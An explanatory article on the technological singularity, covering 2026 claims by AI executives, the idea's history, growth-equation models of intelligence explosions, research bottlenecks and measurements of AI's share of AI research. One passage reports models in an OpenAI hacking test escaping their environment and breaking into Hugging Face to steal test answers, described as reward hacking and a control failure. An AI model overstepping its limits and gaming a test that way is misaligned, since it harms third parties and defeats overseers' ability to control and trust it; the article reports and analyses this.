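# The Technological Singularity: who expects it within a few years, why, and what they ask of governments

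## What do people mean by the Singularity?

The technological singularity, usually shortened to "the Singularity", is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people make technological change too fast for anyone to predict or control. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and for most of its history it was discussed mainly in science fiction and among a small circle of futurists and computer scientists. In 2026 the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems began saying publicly that the Singularity was near or had already begun. They did not all mean the same thing, and most researchers whom journalists asked to respond thought it had not happened.

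### The claims of 2026

LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, had said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". He compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole past which nothing can return. By the end of the month he was less definite. In response to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another, he wrote of "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

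Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was more cautious. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he told the audience at Google's developer conference on 19 May. He chose the line deliberately. "We debated it back and forth," he said afterwards to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he predicted that people would realise ten years later that they had been in the foothills at the time.

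The bluntest statements came in July. Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July; Fortune (2026) reported that he was replying to a post about recent AI advances. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast episode that its host's listing, Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), dates to 25 July. Musk was therefore three days ahead, or more than six months ahead if his January remark counts, but press reports disagree about the order. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, described Musk as endorsing Altman's framing, while The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* has Musk speaking "a few weeks" before Altman. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman also said that AI had been moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping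 point.

On 19 August the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, joined in with a letter to investors. "We decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity," they wrote, citing "a large inflection in long-run trends" such as the rate at which people found new firms (Stripe, 2026). That wording is more modest than the version in *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), which quoted them as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity". Patrick Collison was already counting from 1 January when he opened a company conference on 29 April by calling it "day 119 of the singularity", according to *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (The Blaze, 2026).

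Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lectured in October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. He said that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

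Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value goes to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the term to history. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation in which von Neumann said that ever-accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds the idea earlier, in the work of the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration", which he eventually applied to human thought as well.

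Ulam's recollection concerns technology in general. The British statistician I. J. Good brought machine intelligence into the idea in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

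Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined Good's machine with von Neumann's word. In a 1983 magazine piece, he likened what follows the creation of greater-than-human minds to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His point was mainly that foresight has limits. A novelist cannot write a convincing character who is far cleverer than the novelist, and Vinge thought forecasters had the same problem. He was more certain that such minds would come than of how they would, and Fisher and Severini note that in 1983 he called the technical process that would lead there "not important". A decade later, in a paper for NASA, he argued that accelerating technology would eventually lead to an explosion of Good's kind, and that competition would stop anyone from holding back because there was so much to gain by being first. In a passage quoted in Live Science's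 *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he wrote that the onset would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that the event that set it off would likely surprise even the researchers involved.

Most people who know the word got it from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, through his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In his version, machine intelligence exceeds all human brainpower combined, and people merge with it through brain implants and nanotechnology. He bases this forecast on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technology as a whole grows exponentially, and he expects the Singularity in 2045.

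### Three meanings that pull apart

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were mixing up three separate ideas, all called "the Singularity."

- **Accelerating change**, the idea he associated with Kurzweil. Technology grows exponentially while human intuition expects straight lines, so most people underestimate what is coming. Anyone who plots the curve can forecast it fairly well.
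- **The event horizon**, Vinge's idea. Once minds smarter than ours shape events, our models of the future stop working.
- **The intelligence explosion**, Good's idea. Intelligence produces technology, technology starts to improve intelligence, and the loop feeds itself.

Yudkowsky argued that these ideas contradict one another in their strong forms. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. If that is valid, there is no event horizon. If Good is right, the old curve should fail at that moment, because machines take over from the human researchers who had been setting the pace.

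A quantity that doubles every year grows without limit but never reaches infinity at any date, and its curve has the same shape wherever one starts on it. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three), an endless series of doublings fits inside two years. The quantity then goes to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Kurzweil's exponential is the first kind of growth and Good's loop, in its strongest form, is the second, though physical limits would stop any real process well short of infinity.

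The event horizon and the explosion are also separate ideas. Biologically enhanced people could make the future unforeseeable without a rapid loop of self-improvement. Writers who expect an explosion often describe in some detail what a superintelligent machine would do, which a strict event horizon would make impossible. The term also has more than these three meanings. Fisher and Severini cite a 2013 survey by the researcher Anders Sandberg that found nine overlapping theories.

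### The terms in between

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though authors differ on how many tasks and which people it must match. Fisher and Severini ask for human-level performance "across a range of different tasks". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is far stricter. He and the AI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that an AGI should do as well as the best human experts. The list in Live Science includes writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

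Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and it may be fast (weeks or months) or slow (many years). Recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's loop, would drive takeoff. AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do that research better.

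The textbook order is therefore AGI, then recursive self-improvement and takeoff, then superintelligence, then the Singularity, but this order is not fixed. AI research is only one occupation, so a system could become excellent at it while remaining poor at much else. Self-improvement would then come before AGI and help to produce it. The distance between AGI and the Singularity explains how Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, could say in March that AGI had effectively arrived (Shivam) and later dismiss talk of the Singularity as "made up" (The Week).

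Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, has to hold at every stage of this sequence. Clark gave a numerical example of how this could fail in an essay that The Decoder summarises in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If a method passes on the intended behaviour with 99.9 per cent accuracy each time a system trains its successor, the accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 60 per cent after 500.

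### How the claims measure up

Stripe's claim is about accelerating change. The company told Kahn that incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up companies, had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year. But Stripe sells to AI start-ups, and the Collisons themselves mention that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it, which creates selection effects. The increase looks smaller in national data. Kahn cites an analysis by the Nasdaq Economic Institute in which one-person firms rose by 20 per cent from 2025 while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. Something has probably changed in how people start businesses, but Vinge would not have called it a Singularity, because his definition required superintelligence.

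Altman's version, an exponential with no tipping point, has a different problem. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. People would therefore feel at every point that they had reached the decisive moment, so the feeling is poor evidence that they have. This objection doesn't apply to Stripe's version, because data can show a break in a trend.

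Clark's October claim is also about acceleration, specifically of science. Kahn reports that Clark, with a nod to Vinge, defined the Singularity as the moment when AI speeds up scientific progress to a pace that people will struggle to match. His best example is mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians may need months or years to work through the papers. Clark did not announce that Good's loop had closed. In June he and his colleague Marina Favaro had described a system that designs and trains its own successors, but they stressed that this had not happened and was not inevitable, according to The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*.

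The event-horizon meaning is the hardest to test. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), compared the situation to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the horizon without noticing any change. If that is right, nobody inside can confirm or refute Musk's January claim. One can still ask whether people have lost control. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, thinks they have and sides with Altman. He cites an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. With their safeguards deliberately weakened, the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University saw this as reward hacking, meaning that the models kept to their objective but pursued a high score in a way nobody intended.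 Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the same university, blamed incompetent security. Marcus added that we can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". On these accounts, the incident was a single serious failure of control, still some way from a point of no return.

The people announcing the Singularity also still act as though prediction is possible. Clark's lecture included a scenario for American output in 2030. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity," Altman wrote that we had already passed the event horizon, but he also gave a year for the arrival of useful robots.

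The 2026 claims so far do not meet Good's definition, and several of the people making them largely concede this. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, given Altman's remark that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Bostrom granted that there were "first stirrings" of self-improvement but said that today's systems lack continual learning, the ability to build up experience on the job.

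Altman's written wording is close to Bostrom's. "The Gentle Singularity" claims that "the takeoff has started" but describes a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which Altman says is different from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. He left out that qualification in his podcast remark. A speaker in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* went further and said we are already in the Singularity, but in its slow part, "before it elbows up with self-improvement". That would be a contradiction in Good's account, where the explosion consists of self-improvement.

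Marcus complained that none of the chief executives making the claim had defined the term. That is a fair criticism of Altman's podcast remark, but less fair to Stripe or Clark. Some critics add requirements that are not part of any of the three meanings. The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything", and the analyst Brian Jackson said that a real Singularity would involve AI setting its own goals. Good's argument doesn't require a machine to want anything or set its own goals, because one that designed better machines purely on instruction would still start the loop.

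### Three separate beliefs

Three beliefs underlie the dispute over the word "Singularity": that it will happen, that it will happen soon, and that it will be either very good or very bad. People often hold all three, but accepting one doesn't require accepting them all.

Fisher and Severini think the question of whether AI will transform society should come before the question of whether the change will help or harm, and they complain that public debate skips the first question. They find that people who expect a transformation disagree about how certain it is. Vinge and Kurzweil held it to be inevitable. Bostrom thought it likely, provided that current trends continue and that superintelligence is technically feasible.

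A person can accept every step of Good's argument and still expect the machine to be a hundred years away. Marcus doubts that there will be one magic moment, and is confident that if there is, it will not come this decade. Altman and Clark both say that the Singularity has begun, but they differ on how much there is to fear from it. Altman expects something "hugely positive", while Clark told the officials in Bangkok to prepare for "great wealth and potentially great peril", as quoted in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026).

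## Why would AI progress run away?

I. J. Good argued in only a few sentences that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. To work out what he was assuming, philosophers later broke his argument into premises, and economists turned it into an equation whose behaviour depends mainly on one number.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that opponents could see exactly which step they had to deny. In his terms, "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then gave three premises:

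1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long. Each of his premises holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still reject every claim made in 2026 that superintelligence is a few years away.

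The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk. In an article for the think tank IEET, he complained that Chalmers refused to define the three levels and gave no reason for any of the premises. The printed paper does include the definitions above and a long defence of the equivalence premise.

That defence relies on brain emulation. It holds that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose all objected, for different reasons, that no computer program can do what a human mind does. Chalmers replied that the machine need not be a conventional computer. If brains exploit some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that exploits it too. John Searle objected that a simulated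 brain might behave intelligently without having a mind at all. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour, because a system that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. AI companies do not build their systems by copying brains, so the emulation argument now matters mostly as a reason to think human-level machines are possible.

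The extension premise looks easier, but its support depends on how engineers reach human-level AI. Computers keep getting better, and Chalmers found it natural to think that AI+ would be "just around the corner" from AI. Brain emulation gives the premise little support, because engineers who copied a brain neuron by neuron might not know how to make the copy cleverer. Running it faster would not count, because Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate. The usual reply is that engineers will probably reach human level by a method they can push further. If more computing power, more data and better algorithms got a system that far, further gains in each should take it past us. This reply is good as long as the method doesn't depend on imitating people, since a system that learned only from human examples would have less to learn from once it matched them.

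The amplification premise is Good's idea, and Chalmers explains why the improvement would continue. People designed the first machine, so if it is better at design than people are, it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

But intelligence could keep rising with each redesign and still not rise far. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never gets past twenty. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains were anywhere near the physical limits, so there should be room for large gains. That doesn't show, though, that each machine will find the next improvement as easily as its designers found the last one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good's explosion may not follow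 if ideas become harder to find or if some other input to research runs short.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil argues from the history of computing, and his argument does not depend on a machine that redesigns itself. Computing power per dollar grew exponentially through most of the twentieth century, across five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil attributes this growth to a feedback loop within technology as a whole, in which people use each generation of tools to make the next. He expects the trend to make computers far more powerful than human brains.

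Critics answer that no single technology improves exponentially for long. Progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then levelling off as engineers use up the available improvements. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives world population as another example of rapid growth that does not last. It grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, and forecasters now expect it to flatten out by 2100. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but he argues that engineers then have a strong incentive to find a replacement, and that the successive S-curves combine into one long exponential. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way.

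The history of computing fits his answer, but sustaining the growth took increasing effort. Moore's law is the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. According to an economic study that Thorstad cites, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained the doublings only by devoting vastly more labour and capital to them. Kurzweil's curve therefore partly reflects growing effort, and progress would probably have slowed if that effort had stopped growing. The curve also doesn't guarantee that a new technology will be ready when silicon chips level off.

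Faster hardware also does not guarantee more intelligent machines. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the biggest obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, which made hardware trends a poor guide. That objection is somewhat weaker now. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and they note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on this growth.

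### The growth equation

Neither Good nor Kurzweil settles whether progress would speed up, hold steady or fade once AI did the research. To study that question, researchers commonly use this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement. If r is below 1, the speed less than doubles, and if r is above 1, it more than doubles. The table starts from A = 1, with k = 1 a year.

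| r | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | A after 2 years | Time for each successive fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 | 2 years, 4 years, 8 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 1.4 years every time |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite | 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year |

With r = 0.5, capability still grows without limit, but each fourfold gain takes twice as long as the one before. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 1.5, each fourfold gain takes half as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite after two years, which is a mathematical singularity. The curves are much harder to tell apart early on. After one year, A is 4 with r = 1.5 and 2.7 with r = 1, a difference that a rough measure of capability could miss.

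The value of r comes from the economics of research. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the existing stock of ideas, A:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In this equation, δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays fixed, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because the population was growing too.

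Once AI does the research, the researchers are software. Let A now stand for the efficiency of that software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Replacing L with CA gives A a total exponent of

r = 1 + λ − β

Ord (2026) sets out this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Growth explodes if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling lowers it by about 13 per cent, so growth slows even though machines are doing all the research. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough to produce an explosion.

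Nobody knows λ and β well. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) borrows estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues, which give r = 1.39. If software starts out improving at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after about 17 months. The paper offers these numbers only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on λ. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas duplicated effort would make progress less than double. Ord doesn't allow a λ above 1 in his version of the model. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion.

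It also matters what A measures, because a million copies of a mediocre researcher are not equivalent to one brilliant researcher. Ord therefore says that this model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, though he treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. Higher efficiency gives more research per chip, while higher capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks in that model complement one another, so extra automated work does not make up for a shortage of human work.

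### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a result of the formula's particular shape. He considers a different one:

dA/dt = A log A

This could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Starting from A = 2 and measuring time in years, A reaches about 168 after two years and passes a million after three, but it never becomes infinite. Kurzweil preferred this version. In a 2003 exchange with Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he said it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

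Adding up the time that each small gain in capability takes, all the way to infinite capability, distinguishes the two kinds of growth. If the total is finite, there is a singularity. If capability A grows at a rate of A log A, the gains come faster and faster, but the total time is still infinite, so there is no singularity.

Ord's more important result concerns how long each trip around the loop takes. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system cannot help build its successor until its own training is finished, and the successor takes time to train too. Suppose each round of improvement takes half as long as the last, so the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years, so total capability goes to infinity at the two-year mark even if each round adds only one unit.

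If every round takes a full year, there are only two rounds in two years, and two finite gains add up to something finite, however large they are. For example, if each round adds the square of the current capability, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million in the fifth year. The continuous version of the same process, dA/dt = A², would by contrast have reached infinity after one year.

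The rounds have to shrink quickly enough for their total length to be finite, though they don't have to halve each time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their lengths add up to an infinite time. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the early AI researchers, described a process in which the rounds would shrink quickly enough. If AI systems did the work of speeding up computers, each doubling of speed would halve the time they needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, a singularity would follow four years after the start. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting cleverer. Ord's result complicates that separation, because intelligence can only go to infinity at a finite date if the rounds get shorter, even though it can grow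 very quickly in rounds of fixed length.

Li and colleagues get the same answer from a different model, in which any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents the explosion. When they let improvements arrive at random times, the explosion has a range of possible dates instead of one, and the relative uncertainty about the time remaining does not shrink as the explosion gets closer.

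Real improvement loops differ greatly in length. Ord gives the examples of redesigning the software around a model, which takes seconds, and improving how a company trains one, which takes months. Designing a successor to the ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. He doubts that the shortest loops could run away by themselves, because they change little of what makes a system capable. He finds it plausible that each round of improvement would get shorter as AI took over the work, until the rounds reached a minimum length. In that case, progress would accelerate from today's exponential to a much steeper one and eventually level off.

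This makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. Some measure of AI could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and continue in that pattern without ever reaching infinity, though many people would take those figures as the start of a singularity. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the curve's shape, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

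The choice of measure causes problems too. The research group METR publishes a "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system that never failed at tasks like METR's would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job, because the tasks do not test for them.

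### What could hold the loop back

AI research requires experiments as well as thought, and experiments require chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing power. If they substitute well, a vast number of AI researchers could manage with the existing chips by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully, but otherwise most of them would be waiting for computer time.

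Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, an explosion is possible without more chips if the returns to research are high enough. When σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. The more the companies shifted towards computing power in response, the better a substitute for researchers it must be. When they used raw computing power as the measure, σ came out at 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

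But researchers may need to test their ideas on something close to the size of a leading model, and the leading models kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-full-size experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments. Better algorithms would not relieve the shortage, because they make each chip go further for the leading models as much as for the experiments.

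The same data therefore support opposite answers, and there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing was always one third of its training computing. The exact fraction matters little, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ in the result that favours an explosion fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, later called these findings inconclusive.

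Companies could get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand experiments on the chips that one full-size test would need. But a one-off gain like that would not change the conditions for an explosion, because the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. Companies can also buy more chips with the money their AI earns. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fullest model, but they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop, and electricity or capital may run short.

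An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt" and think AI is very likely to be better at some parts of the work than at others. It is most likely to be better at jobs whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. AI could then improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but more slowly at work in the rest of the economy.

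Some experiments take a long time no matter who designs them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that made discoveries by testing hypotheses. The more intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but every agent waited equally long for a result. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis available needed 902 units of time in a simulated physical setting, where each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting, where each test took one unit.

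These figures follow from Luuk's assumption in the simulation that testing time is fixed, so they aren't evidence for it. A smarter agent might invent a quicker test. Luuk also accepts that the constraint is much weaker in purely digital work, including much of AI research. Slow physical tests are therefore a better reason to doubt that superintelligence would transform medicine or manufacturing within weeks than to doubt that software could improve itself.

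Thorstad makes a more general objection. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that anyone has justified the growth rates that are supposed to follow. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the increase would still take twenty. In Nick Bostrom's model, by contrast, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousandfold increase just before the 18-month mark, and goes to infinity at that mark. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that the history of research is evidence against it. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

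The drug figures are evidence that ideas get harder to find, which β already accounts for in the growth equation. They are much weaker evidence about λ, because no drug discovery has ever doubled the number of drug researchers. AI research might work differently, so declining productivity in other fields cannot settle whether r is above 1. Still, Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with the people who predict an explosion. Their prediction requires the feedback to stay strong while capability grows by many orders of magnitude, and a few years of fast progress cannot establish that. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

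### How high and how fast

The people who build these models generally expect growth to level off. They read the infinite value as a sign that the equation stops applying at some earlier point, and Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone in the field expects infinite intelligence. The dispute is about how high the plateau is and how quickly AI would reach it.

Ord lists several points at which an intelligence explosion might end. It could continue to the physical limits of what any intelligence can do, or stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks allow. It could stop sooner for lack of training data, especially about skills that people can't put into words, or almost at once because the AI system that began it had some basic weakness. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and might be unable to predict a chaotic system,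 though writers on the subject sometimes assume that an explosion would reach the highest of these limits and produce something close to omniscience.

A low plateau would make the most dramatic forecasts wrong, but progress at a finite growth rate could still be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress, and he thinks this alone would introduce many of the dangers of an explosion.

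## Has the self-improvement loop begun?

People who say that AI has started to improve itself may mean that AI helps with AI research, that this help makes the research measurably faster, or that each gain in capability brings the next one sooner. Only the third would be Good's loop. AI now clearly helps with the research, and in November 2026 an outside study found it likely that this help had sped up progress at one company, Anthropic. Nobody has yet shown that the speedup can sustain itself.

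### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure does not show who decided what the code should do.

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. People write more code of marginal value when writing it takes almost no effort, so this does not mean that research output has grown eightfold. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still makes it plausible that coding agents alone more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done.

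In September Anthropic published a more direct measure of AI's role in research. By its count, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" is used in a limited sense, because people still supervise the work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a step towards the fully automated researcher it wants by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had still needed to intervene in more than half of the successful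 agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Li and colleagues, who point out that this figure tracks the agents' operation and doesn't estimate how much useful research they do. OpenAI warned that a growing supply of computing power makes such figures hard to interpret. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

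In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that nobody had broken into well-defined tasks. They gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and both companies have since built stronger models, but the cases show that an agent can complete every technical step of a project without producing research that experts accept.

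### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 8 for the accelerated work and 20 for the rest, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if the accelerated work took no time, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

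| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI does most research work quickly, speeding it up further adds little. Large gains then have to come from the parts people still do, such as choosing the question, judging whether a result is sound, or waiting for an experiment to finish. A rise in the share of research that Claude can lead would therefore matter more than another jump in the amount of code it writes.

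The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they may use cheap labour for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as running an analysis in ten different ways. The extra analyses have some value, but usually less than you would expect from their number.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust later surveys. In one of these, from METR's *Featured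 Research*, 349 technical workers estimated how far AI had raised the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR doubted that the gain was really that large.

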